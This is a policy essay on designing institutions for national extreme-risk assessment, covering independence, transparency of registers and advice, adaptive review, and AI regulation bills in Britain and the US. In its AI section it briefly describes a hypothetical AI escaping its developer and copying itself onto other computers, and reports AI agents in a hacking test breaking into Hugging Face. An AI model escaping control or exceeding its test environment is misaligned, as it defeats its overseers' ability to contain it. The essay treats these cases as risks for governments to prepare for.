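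Hungary's commissioner started in 2008 and was elected by parliament. The commissioner had to be an environmental lawyer and couldn't have belonged to a party or held political office in the previous four years. The office investigated complaints under the constitutional right to a healthy environment, handled more than 200 substantial cases a year, and could call for an end to damaging activities, with police backing.

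In 2010 the Fidesz party won a majority large enough to write a new constitution. The government merged the country's four commissioners into one office, cut the budget and greatly reduced the powers that protected future generations. Jones and colleagues think the commissioner's interventions against government and private interests probably created pressure for these changes. That is plausible, but the other three commissioners also lost their separate offices, so Fidesz may have wanted fewer independent bodies in general.

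The override model may explain why a powerful body can be short-lived. Suppose, with the same b and k as before, that a body recommends three measures, each costing 90 and worth 100. Cancelling one gains the government 50, which is less than 60, so it respects each recommendation. But abolishing the body would let it cancel all three and gain 150. If abolition costs the government 140, it will abolish the body even though it would not have overridden any single recommendation, and society will lose three worthwhile measures. The gain from abolition grows with the number of such measures, so a body that achieves more needs more protection against being closed.

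Limiting a body's formal power does not reliably protect it from closure. Jones and colleagues conclude that new bodies should start with little formal power, and Finland's weak but long-lived committee supports this view. But Britain's Sustainable Development Commission could only advise and criticise, and the government still closed it in 2010. The Commission had no statute of its own, and its closure helped persuade Welsh politicians to put their own commissioner into law. Giving the next body a basis in law seems a better response to the closure than keeping that body quiet.

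### The costs of protection

Ministers have less reason to listen to people they can't choose, direct or dismiss. An independent body may also hear about decisions too late to affect them, because officials share early drafts with colleagues they trust to keep them confidential. New Zealand's Climate Change Commission had strong rules on appointments, but the government rejected its advice on methane and then narrowed its remit. A unit close to the prime minister has less protection, but it might have changed the methane policy in a private meeting before the government announced it.

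A protected body can also be wrong, and the same k that kept a short-sighted government from rejecting good advice can then keep a government from cancelling a mistake it has noticed. Suppose the body values a measure at 100, but the measure is really worth 50 and costs 70. The government, with b at 0.4, values the measure at 20 and would gain 50 by cancelling it. It would lose 60 by overriding the body, so the measure goes ahead and society loses 20.

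Mistakes of this kind are likely with extreme risks, because a body might go fifty years without an event that reveals them. If New Zealand had had a strongly protected body of influenza experts in 2015, a minister who wanted to plan for coronaviruses might have found it harder to do so. Lewis assumes that protected agencies in the United States stay close to what Congress wanted when it created them. This helps when later politicians want to abandon a sound long-term project, but it also preserves the agency's original assumptions.

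The law could make it easier for ministers to override the body's advice when the body has made an error. For example, a government that rejected the advice could ask an outside panel to check the calculations. If the panel found a serious mistake, ministers would only have to publish its report. Otherwise, they would still have to win a vote. But the panel couldn't decide whether advice based on correct calculations was worth the cost.

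### Party pressure and value judgements

Boyd and Wilson want the assessment of extreme risks to be "apolitical", which can mean free of party pressure or free of value judgements. Legal protection can reduce party pressure, such as a minister asking a commissioner to delay a report on fuel shortages until after an election. But someone must still make value judgements, such as how much a death abroad counts compared with a death at home, even if no politician interferes.

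Suppose one risk is expected to kill 100 people a year at home and nobody abroad, while another is expected to kill 20 at home and 10,000 abroad. The first ranks higher if foreign deaths are ignored, but the second ranks higher if a foreign death counts for more than 1/125 of a domestic one. Epidemiologists can improve the estimates of deaths, but they aren't trained to decide what that fraction should be.

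Boyd and Wilson make such a judgement themselves when they criticise politics for overlooking some moral considerations, such as the immense value that intelligent life on Earth might have if it exists nowhere else in the universe. Many people would agree, but others would put far more weight on people alive today. A body that built the first view into its ranking would be taking a side on this moral question, even if it were completely free of party influence.

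Experts may take sides without noticing. Nathan and Hyams cite earlier interview studies in which science policymakers tended to treat choices about values as complex technical decisions. Critics of national risk registers make a similar complaint. Strong independence could make the problem worse, since a reputation for neutrality discourages people from asking what value judgments went into the numbers.

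A better division would let elected politicians choose the weights while the body alone estimated the probabilities and the damage. A minister could then tell the body to count each foreign death as a tenth of a domestic one, but could not tell it how many deaths to estimate. Voters could hold ministers responsible for the weights. Ministers could still abuse this power by choosing weights that lowered the ranking of a risk that was expensive to address. The law could make that harder by requiring them to publish the weights before the assessment began.

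## Transparency: what to publish, what to withhold, and the effect on advice

If ministers must publish the weights they choose, outsiders can check whether the choice was meant to push an expensive risk down the ranking. A government could publish much more than the weights. For pandemics, it could publish their inclusion in its list of national risks, the method and scores behind that entry, the advice officials gave ministers, and the discussion that led to the advice.

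Publishing the list of risks does little harm, and its main benefit is that readers can see what is missing. Publishing the scores and scenarios lets specialists check them for mistakes, but can also help an attacker. If the advice is published, readers can see whether ministers followed it, but trust between ministers and their officials is somewhat weakened. Publishing a record of the discussion shows who argued for what, and is the most likely of the four to change what people are willing to say.

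### Errors that outsiders might have found

The House of Lords committee on extreme risks wanted the government to stop defaulting to secrecy, which it believed had hampered preparedness, according to the House of Lords' *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. Britain had estimated that a new infectious disease could cause up to 100 deaths, but about 211,000 people had died of Covid-19 by the time the Lords debated the committee's report (2023). The director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had told the committee that governments around the world regarded Britain's risk assessment as a gold standard.

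The estimate of 100 deaths was in the public register and nobody got it corrected, so it is a weaker argument for openness than it seems. Outsiders couldn't see the reasoning behind it, which relied on SARS and MERS. A virologist who knew this could have explained why those outbreaks made a poor upper limit, although officials might have ignored the explanation. The case therefore supports publishing the reasoning along with the score.

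Outsiders who got a closer look seem to have improved the assessment. A Royal Academy of Engineering team led by the chemical engineer Joan Cordiner reviewed it before the 2023 edition. Officials then declassified more information and added variations of the worst-case scenario where these required different planning, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register*. The university employs Cordiner, so it has an interest in praising the review, but the government also credited the review with changes to the method.

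Publishing even a bare list can reveal a gap in responsibility. By May 2024 DPMC had published a list of New Zealand's national risks and the agency coordinating work on each. For space weather, which can damage power grids and satellites, the agency was listed as "To be confirmed", so any MP could have asked why nobody was in charge. The current list names the business ministry, though it's impossible to tell whether publication contributed to the change.

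Openness should also help the public decide which risks to accept, but a risk register alone doesn't give them enough information. Boyd and Wilson want governments to also publish a list of measures that would reduce the risks, so that people can debate which ones to fund. Someone who knows only that a volcanic winter is possible can't judge whether a food reserve would be worth the money. British officials have not written their register for this purpose either. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* described the 2023 edition as a document for emergency planners, businesses and academics rather than the general public.

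Publishing a risk should also make it harder for ministers to ignore, since journalists and opposition MPs can quote the entry after a disaster. But this pressure is weak. New Zealand's health ministry dismissed a poor public score for pandemic readiness in 2019 and faced few consequences until the pandemic.

### What secrecy protects

An assessment that identifies the few substations whose loss would black out the country is useful to a saboteur. One that describes how someone might make a virus more contagious could help a terrorist, even if its estimate of deaths is harmless. A government that published its estimate of the chance of war with a named country would offend that country and perhaps alarm its own allies. If it announced that a particular bank was likely to fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure.

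These are good reasons to withhold particular facts, but they rarely justify withholding a whole assessment. Publishing an assessment of volcanic risk doesn't make an eruption more likely. Officials can usually describe a blackout without naming the substations, or a war without naming the countries, as the British register does in its entry for a nuclear miscalculation "not involving the UK or its allies".

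Officials tend to withhold more than these reasons require, because they may lose their jobs for releasing something harmful but probably won't face consequences for withholding something harmless. Secrecy also hides weak work. Two former government chief scientific advisers were among those who called for less secrecy, according to Research Professional News' *Next iteration of National Security Risk Assessment could be more open*. One of them, Mark Walport, told the Lords inquiry that there had been "far too little transparency" from the government's scientific advisory group early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

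The classified British assessment already has many readers outside central government, because the Cabinet Office shares it with local resilience forums, the groups of emergency services and other bodies that plan for disasters in each area. England alone has 38 of these forums. Showing the assessment to a few dozen more scientists with security clearance would add fairly little risk.

### What Britain and New Zealand publish

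In 2020 an official told the House of Lords inquiry that the classified assessment covered around 130 risks and that the overwhelming majority also appeared in the public register. The register's 2023 edition was the first to follow the structure and content of the classified version. In his foreword to that edition, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, gave national security and commercial confidentiality as examples of reasons for leaving something out (Dowden, 2023).

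The 2026 edition of the UK government's guide gives a likelihood and an impact for its risks, so outsiders can disagree with particular judgements. It gives nuclear miscalculation a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent and an impact of 4 out of 5. A researcher who studies nuclear winter can ask why the impact is below the maximum, and whether officials considered what would happen to food imports. But the guide also acknowledges that "some highly sensitive areas" are missing or have no entry of their own. It doesn't say how many, so readers can't judge how much of the total risk they are seeing.

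Some information is also scattered among documents. Jarvis, a minister, told an MP in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the science department's AI risk register includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The government covers AI in its analysis of chronic risks, which is separate from the national register, so a reader of the national register can't compare such a scenario with a pandemic.

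New Zealand now publishes its once-secret risk register as a list, but still without likelihoods, impact scores or scenarios. The version available in May 2024 had 42 risks, and DPMC's current one has 28. Without scores, readers can't tell why the list has changed. The earlier version had separate entries for weapons proliferation and an energy price shock, which the current one lacks. Officials may have judged these risks small or folded them into broader entries such as major trade disruption. The difference matters because Boyd and Wilson found only one phrase about liquid fuel in the version that went to Parliament in February 2026, just before that year's fuel crisis.

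### New Zealand's five-day rule

New Zealand has gone further towards transparency with advice to ministers than with its register. According to the National Party, Cabinet agreed in July 2026 that in a future pandemic the government would publish, within five working days, the advice behind any major decision affecting individual rights. The commitment followed the Royal Commission's finding that ministers had sometimes restricted rights without publishing the supporting advice, and in some cases against the public health advice at the time.

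A circular from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) ordinarily requires departments to publish Cabinet papers within 30 business days (about six weeks) of a final decision, unless they have a good reason not to. The country's strictest lockdown in 2020 lasted about five weeks, so under this rule it could have ended before anyone outside government saw the advice for it.

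Prompt publication could also help prevent disputes about what ministers knew, such as the one over vaccine mandates. The Commission found that ministers had not received the full advice of a group of vaccine experts on requiring two doses for 12- to 17-year-olds. The Ministry of Health later disputed this, saying a Cabinet paper in March 2022 had referred to the fuller advice. Four years after the event, the Commission and the ministry still disagreed about what ministers had known. The government has now published all of the group's advice, and the ministry has promised that ministers will formally acknowledge receiving clinical advice.

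But the new rule has large gaps. It takes effect only in a pandemic, so it wouldn't cover fuel rationing after a distant war. It covers decisions that restrict rights, but not a decision to leave an old plan alone in a year without an emergency, which is where New Zealand's preparations went wrong before Covid-19. Lynch reports that it is also subject to the Official Information Act. That law lets officials withhold some material to protect the "free and frank" expression of opinions, and this exception could cover much of the advice people would most want to read. A lot will depend on the detailed instructions to departments, which officials were due to write by 30 September 2026.

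### How publicity can make advisers agree

The "free and frank" exception assumes that advisers are less honest when they expect the public to read their advice. People who make this argument often benefit from privacy, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, provides a version that doesn't rely on their testimony. Economists had shown that under some conditions an employer is never worse off for knowing more about an employee. Prat found that the employer can be worse off when the employee is an expert who wants to look able, depending on whether the employer sees what the expert did or how things turned out.

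Prat's main example is abstract, but it can be applied to pandemic planning. Suppose the next pandemic is equally likely to be influenza or a coronavirus, and the government prepares for whichever one its adviser names. Half of advisers are good. If influenza is coming, a good adviser always recognises the signs, but if a coronavirus is coming, even a good adviser can only guess. A bad adviser guesses in both cases. Advisers don't know which type they are, and each wants people to think they are good.

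If observers learn only whether the preparations were right, the adviser's best strategy is to be right as often as possible, which means following the evidence. The country then prepares for the right disease five times in eight. If observers also learn which disease the adviser named, they can work out the chance that the adviser is good. The table shows what they would conclude if they expected honest advice.

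| Adviser names | Influenza arrives | A coronavirus arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 2 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| Coronavirus | 0 | 1 in 2 |

Naming influenza never looks worse than naming a coronavirus, and it looks much better if influenza arrives. An adviser will therefore name influenza even when their evidence points to a coronavirus. Once all advisers do this, the country prepares for the right disease only half the time, and nobody learns which advisers are good. The example is artificial, because in reality people would see which disease arrived and could work out what the adviser had said. But it shows how experts could all recommend the same plan without believing in it or coordinating.

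Publishing advice can discourage honesty when one answer makes an adviser look much more capable than the other. In this example, if good advisers could recognise a coming coronavirus at least three times in four, advisers would still give honest advice when it was published, and observers would also get better at telling good advisers from bad ones.

Rare catastrophes make the problem worse, because people seldom find out who was right. In Prat's model, advisers hold back from giving the impressive answer only because they fear events will prove it wrong. Suppose good advisers can recognise a coming coronavirus four times in five. If everybody eventually learns which disease came, publishing the advice does no harm. But once the chance of learning this falls below about two in three, advisers do better by always naming influenza. For nuclear winter, the chance that events will test the advice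 during an adviser's career is probably far lower, so observers have to judge the advice by how expert it sounds.

Keeping both advice and results secret removes an adviser's reason to conform, but also the chance to build a reputation for careful work. A central risk body could instead create results that people can see sooner. It could publish forecasts for the coming year and check them later, or compare a plan's assumptions with what happened in an exercise. These tests wouldn't show who was right about nuclear winter, but they would put careless advisers' reputations at risk.

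### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence on these effects comes from the committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterward. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for everything they said from then on.

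Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tested this in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* by comparing what the 19 people then on the committee said at meetings in the four years before and after the discovery. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used software that groups words into topics to measure how widely each person ranged across topics and how closely they kept to their colleagues' topics. They also used the topics to estimate how likely each member was to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposal.

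The three economists compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings, because the economy had changed too and a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Newcomers still have a reputation to build, so publication should affect them most. The economists also separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, from the debate about what to do, where they have to respond to the chairman and each other.

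| After publication became likely | Average change for all members | Extra change for members with 20 years' less experience |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used in discussing the economy | Up 53% | Up 48% |
| Statements in the policy debate | Down 16% | Down 34% |
| Questions in the policy debate | Down 29% | Down 52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | Up 3.5% |

Publication seems to have made newer members prepare more, as they cited more data and raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. It also made them more cautious in the policy debate, where they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and became less likely to disagree with the chairman.

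To compare the gain from preparation with the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics each member raised reappeared in what others said later. Newer members gained influence over their colleagues, including over Greenspan at the following meeting. They concluded that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity.

That conclusion is less certain than the two separate effects. Colleagues may pick up a topic because it is safe rather than informative, and the study doesn't show that interest-rate decisions improved. The evidence on dissent is also fragile, because the difference between new and experienced members was no longer statistically significant when the economists used an earlier record of dissent compiled by people reading the transcripts. The results on preparation and participation are stronger, since the economists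 found almost no similar effects when they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990.

The balance could easily be worse for a central risk body. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee find out within a few years whether inflation rose, so an outspoken member who was right can get credit for it. Someone who warned about an engineered virus in 2026 may wait a lifetime to find out whether they were right. On Prat's reasoning, the longer wait would make members more inclined to give safe opinions, although the size of this effect can't be estimated from the Federal Reserve study.

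The Bank of England found a sensible compromise. Its interest-rate committee met for two days each month, debating freely on the first and giving prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Members could still try out half-formed ideas before having to defend their positions on the record.

### A layered rule

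A government could apply the same thinking to extreme risks by setting a different rule for each kind of information.

| Information | When to publish | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| List of risks | Immediately | Entries that would reveal intelligence, though not their number |
| Method, scores and scenarios | With each assessment | Specific weak points, technical details of weapons, and estimates about named countries or companies |
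| Advice to ministers | Within five working days if it supports an emergency restriction on rights, otherwise within 30 | Intelligence and foreign governments' confidences, until a fixed review date |
| Deliberation | Prepared statements after five to eight years | Exploratory discussion |

Publishing advice this quickly conflicts with one implication of Prat's model, that governments should withhold a decision, and the advice behind it, until people can see the results. Sweden does something like this, releasing working papers and internal recommendations only once the government carries out the decision. But the results of preparing for a rare catastrophe may never appear, so waiting for them could keep the advice secret indefinitely. People the government has confined to their homes also have a strong claim to know why, even if publishing the advice makes some advisers more cautious.

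The body can reduce the pressure on experts to conform by publishing its advice under its own name and their individual estimates anonymously. If eight experts put the annual chance of an engineered pandemic anywhere between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000, readers should see that range, but they don't need to know who gave the highest figure. Anonymity can also keep readers from noticing that an expert is consistently careless, so the body could keep the names and check each expert's record privately.

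Someone outside the government should inspect whatever it withholds. A few specialists with security clearance could read the full assessment, question the people who wrote it and challenge any decision to keep parts of it secret. Each year they would publish a short statement on whether the public version gave a fair picture of the classified one. If the public version left out the country's three worst risks, for example, they could say so without naming those risks.

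These inspectors would be unable to explain their most important criticisms in public, and a government that controlled their clearance could remove a difficult inspector by withdrawing it. Parliament should therefore choose the inspectors, and the law should require the government to give Parliament its reasons, in private if necessary, before cutting off an inspector's access.

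## Adaptiveness: keeping up with new risks without losing commitments

An inspector who reads a full classified assessment can vouch only for what it contained that day. A new virus may start to spread a month later, or researchers may find an easy way to do something the assessors had expected to stay difficult for ten years. A central risk body must therefore be able to revise its work, sometimes fundamentally.

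Changes to risk scores, scoring methods and institutions need separate procedures, because some mistakes take longer to correct than others. Officials may raise a virus's score when they learn that it spreads more easily than they thought. They may start to score several cases for each risk when they realise that a single worst case hides the largest disasters. A legislature may turn a unit in the prime minister's department into a commission. A wrong score is easy to correct the following month, but a badly redesigned commission could take years to repair.

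| What changes | Device | Reasonable interval | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate, such as the chance of a pandemic | Rolling reviews, with triggers for early ones | Days to a few years, depending on the risk | Officials update the risks in the news and forget the others |
| The method, such as the number of scenarios per risk | A review on a fixed date | Three to five years | Nobody can compare new scores with old ones |
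| The body itself | A review clause or sunset clause in its statute | About ten years | A hostile government uses the occasion to weaken it |

A trigger is an event that requires officials to reassess a risk early, under a rule agreed beforehand. A review clause requires someone to examine a law by a certain date. A sunset clause ends the law on that date unless the legislature renews it.

### Rolling updates in Britain

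The UK Cabinet Office updates the risks in the classified assessment on a rolling basis, and outside experts check the changed entries. If a strain of bird flu starts to spread between people in March, officials can revise the entry that month instead of waiting for a new edition.

The public register is slower. According to Defence Online, the July 2026 edition added seven risks, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure, and dropped the disruption of Russian gas supplies because Britain had become less dependent on them. One new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed millions of computers worldwide. The entry was added two years after the outage and was not in the 2025 edition.

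Rolling reviews also let officials neglect a risk that nobody is talking about. An entry on volcanic winter could go untouched for a decade while the pandemic entry changed every month. The body could prevent this by setting a maximum age for each entry. The limit could safely be long for volcanic winter, since the chance of a supervolcanic eruption hardly changes in ten years, but it would need to be shorter for pandemics because a single new laboratory technique could change the chance of an engineered one.

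Triggers help with sudden changes. A rule might require a new pandemic assessment within two weeks if doctors in two countries confirm that an animal virus is spreading between people. Agreeing on the rule in advance matters because early evidence is usually ambiguous, and busy officials have reasons to wait for more. People will learn to ignore a trigger that repeatedly raises false alarms, but if the threshold is too high, the reassessment will come too late. Britain is doing some of the groundwork for one slow-moving risk, the collapse of ecosystems. After assessing how this could threaten national security, the government commissioned three years of research that includes work on indicators and early warning.

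### Changing the method, and attacking the plans

The Covid inquiry recommended in July 2024 that officials assess several scenarios for each risk. Officials plan to apply the results of their method review from 2027, which is a long wait for a fairly simple improvement. The review will also build in guidance from November 2025 on how crises affect vulnerable people. But a new method makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. If the pandemic's impact score fell from 5 to 4 in 2027, readers wouldn't know whether the danger had shrunk or the method had changed. Officials could address this by scoring a dozen risks under both methods and publishing both sets of results.

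*A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) gives a deeper reason to keep revising methods. It treats pandemics, food shortages, wars and other global threats as one network, in which a small change can spread and grow with little warning. A government that acts on this network also changes it. If the government builds a food reserve, for example, importers may hold less stock of their own. Officials therefore have to revise their model of how a risk works as well as the numbers they put into it. The argument is convincing for pandemics and AI but much weaker for asteroids, whose orbits don't respond to policy.

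The people who designed a method or wrote a plan are badly placed to find its flaws. A red team reviewing a mass vaccination plan might discover that it relies on the same soldiers another plan would send to drive fuel tankers. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment had its first dedicated red team in 2026, with support from the Government Office for Science.

This is an improvement, but the assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office's progress report mentions "systemic findings" without describing them, so outsiders can't tell whether the team found anything serious. The assessment also starts from the existing worst-case scenarios. A red team that stays within it could show that Britain has too few hospital beds for the pandemic in those scenarios, but it would need permission to challenge the list of risks itself to show that officials have left out a disaster altogether.

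A 2022 US law requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk only every ten years. If each assessment takes a year to write, its evidence will be six years old on average and eleven years old just before the next one appears. That delay is tolerable for supervolcanoes, but for a risk that doubled every two years, a six-year-old estimate would be too low by a factor of 8, and an eleven-year-old one by a factor of about 45.

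### How Britain has classified advanced AI

Britain listed AI as a chronic risk in its 2023 register. That November the government launched the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), which tests advanced models. The science department, which houses the institute, also has a Central AI Risk Function to monitor and assess AI risks across government.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, includes AI among 26 long-term challenges that can erode the economy, security or way of life. The national risk register instead covers acute risks, which are events severe enough to need an emergency response. Officials studied the chronic risks using scenarios and workshops about the future because they judged that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, enduring problems.

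That reasoning suits AI's gradual effects on jobs or public trust much better than it suits loss of control. If an AI system escaped from its developer and began copying itself onto other companies' computers, ministers might have hours to decide whether to disconnect a data centre, so loss of control would be an acute risk by the government's own definition. Officials already have a chronic entry for climate change and acute entries for heatwaves and floods. They could divide AI risks in the same way without changing any law.

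In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office, didn't say whether it would. He said that officials kept all the register's risks under review and pointed to the chronic risk entry and the science department's separate AI risk register. The official list of additions to the July edition doesn't include loss of control.

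The same MP also asked the science department how the government coordinated its preparations for such a scenario. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister there, replied on 5 March that the AI Security Institute was researching the abilities that could help AI evade human control, and that a consortium called the Alignment Project was distributing up to £27m for research on making AI behave as intended. Both are sensible ways to reduce the risk, but the question was about preparedness across government, and research grants don't determine which department would take charge if the scenario occurred. Officials may have a plan that they don't want to discuss, but a minister could have confirmed that one existed without giving details.

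The chronic analysis will probably become outdated quickly. Its foreword calls it a "snapshot in time" and promises a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which can run until 2029. In May 2025, two months before the analysis was published, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, according to its designers, Chollet and colleagues. In November 2026 the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Puzzle scores don't directly measure danger, but an analyst who assumed in mid-2025 that AI would reason poorly for years would have had to redo their analysis well before the next edition.

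In July 2026, the month of the new register, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in an investigation published the next month that about 700 agents had joined the attack. This wasn't a catastrophe, but a trigger for any escape from a test environment would have required the assessors to reconsider the risk of loss of control within weeks.

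### A separate regulator for AI in the United States

American legislators want to create an AI agency within the Commerce Department. The idea appeared in a Senate bill from the previous Congress, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, and is now much more central to the debate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a new regulator in the department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

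| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Official approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets |

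None of these is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them after the current Congress ends in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. The centre could in effect forbid companies from automating AI research completely.

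In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise that their draft legislation is "built to adapt as the technology changes". The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. AI scores on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark rose from 3 to nearly 96 per cent in the same length of time. A new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, but the sponsors could let it apply temporary standards from the start and replace them later.

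An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a detail in a statute can go out of date. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the models the company released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had made the amount of computing a poor guide to what a model could do, so the definition would have excluded some of the most capable models in the world.

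Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." Freedman prefers a competitive market of private verifiers. They might well adapt faster than a legislature, but a developer that can choose its verifier has an incentive to choose a lenient one. A regulator that could revise the threshold each year would solve the same problem with less risk of leniency.

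Congress can sometimes move quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the first FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from a discussion draft to a bill. The executive can be faster still. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but a future president could drop that demand just as quickly.

### Specialist speed and central comparison

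A specialist regulator is clearly faster than a central risk body at noticing new risks. If one of its evaluators worked inside an AI company, they could learn within days that a new model was much better at designing viruses. A central body, with perhaps two people who follow AI, might hear about it only when the company announced the model.

The regulator would be much worse at judging how much AI matters compared with other dangers, because its staff would work on only one risk and its budget would depend on how seriously politicians took that risk. It also couldn't manage the danger outside the companies. If a model helped somebody make a virus, hospitals would need tests and vaccines, which are the health department's job. The main measures in the three American proposals apply to developers, so even a strong regulator would leave much of the planning for a failure to other departments.

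A government could have both and connect them with a trigger. The regulator would measure what models can do, and certain results would require the central body to revise its estimates within, say, 30 days. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that could supply some of these measurements, since the testing centre would track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. In the formula for averted loss, doubling the annual chance of a disaster doubles the return on every programme against it. The central body could therefore move AI programmes up the ranking without reassessing floods or pandemics.

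This arrangement depends on the regulator reporting bad news about the companies it supervises. Regulators sometimes grow close to an industry, and one that had approved a model would be reluctant to announce a month later that the model was dangerous. The central body should therefore be able to send its own experts to repeat a test.

### Sunset clauses and projects that take decades

Some projects to reduce extreme risks outlast several governments. A country might need fifteen years to build a food reserve or protect its power grid against a solar storm, and if a new government cancels the work in year eight, much of the money is wasted. These projects need a body that is hard to weaken. But a government that can change the law to modernise a body can also change it to remove the parts it dislikes, as New Zealand's government planned to do with its Climate Change Commission.

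Britain has often reorganised its institutions while leaving its plans unchanged. The Cabinet Office reorganised its resilience teams in 2022 and again in 2025, yet its War Books, the classified plans for direct threats to the country, were not updated from 2004 until the current revision. Long projects would do better with stable institutions and regularly revised plans.

A sunset clause forces politicians to reconsider a law, but it makes closure the default. Suppose a body needs a renewal vote every five years and has an 80 per cent chance of winning each one. It has about a 33 per cent chance of winning the five votes it needs to last thirty years. Suppose instead that the law requires a review every five years, but the body continues unless the legislature votes to close it. If the chance of closure at each review is 5 per cent, the body has about a 77 per cent chance of lasting thirty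 years. These percentages are invented, but inaction is common in politics, so the default probably matters a great deal.

Sunset clauses make more sense for restrictions and experimental rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an American draft from June 2026 that would have overridden some state laws on AI development for three years. If the federal rules had proved weak, the states would have regained their powers without a vote in Congress. A permanent body needs a review clause instead. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, the main law on emergency planning, works roughly this way, since officials review it regularly while it stays in force.

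Appointments involve a similar choice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July version of that bill for letting the Commerce Secretary appoint the official in charge of AI without the Senate approval that the department's other under secretaries need. It suggests the omission was probably a drafting error. Skipping Senate approval would fill the post faster, but it would also make it easier to appoint somebody who didn't want to enforce the law.

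### Fixing the mandate and budget

One possible compromise is to fix a body's mandate and budget in law but leave its methods and priorities flexible. The mandate should define risks by their consequences rather than their causes. A 2010 law that listed pandemics, nuclear war and volcanoes would have needed an amendment to add AI, whereas a law covering anything that could kill a tenth of humanity would have let the body add AI as soon as it found the danger credible. Technical thresholds, such as 10²⁶ operations for training an AI model, belong in regulations that the body can revise.

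The body should have a minimum budget that rises with costs. At 3 per cent inflation, a fixed £10m would buy only as much after twenty years as about £5.5m buys today, so a government could cut the body's funding in real terms by doing nothing. Ministers should be able to add money when a new risk needs expensive specialists, but a cut should need a vote.

Flexible methods are harder to protect. FEMA switched its risk index to data that its own working group had rejected, without any change to its mandate. The body therefore needs a procedure for changing its method. The procedure could require it to publish its reasons, show how the ranking would look under the old method, and let an outside expert comment before the change takes effect. In an emergency, the body could make the change first and complete these steps within a month.

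A body that follows its latest ranking may also abandon long projects it has already started. In the invented ranking example, the nuclear winter plan beats the flood scheme if the annual chance of nuclear winter is above 1 in 4,000, and pays for itself above 1 in 20,000. If estimates moved between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000, a body that always funded the higher-ranked project would keep starting and stopping the plan. It could instead start the plan when the estimate rose above 1 in 4,000 and stop only after two assessments in a row had put it below 1 in 20,000. Officials could then report every change in the estimate honestly without putting the project at risk each time.

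This rule would work less well for AI, where a programme can become obsolete in two years even though the danger has grown. The government could instead commit money for ten years to reducing the risk and let the specialists move it between projects.

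## Accountability: who answers to whom, and for what

Specialists who can move public money between AI projects for ten years should have to justify their choices to somebody. People mean different things by accountability, but Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it narrowly enough to check an arrangement against. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a minister, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

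This definition excludes several things that governments call accountability. Publishing a risk register doesn't count, because no particular forum has to examine it and officials don't have to answer questions about it. Public consultation doesn't count either, because it comes before the decision and no judgement follows. The consequences can be informal, though, and Bovens includes having to explain a failure in front of television cameras. Auditors usually can't force anyone to act, but they report to a parliament that can put pressure on the minister.

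### Five meanings that conflict

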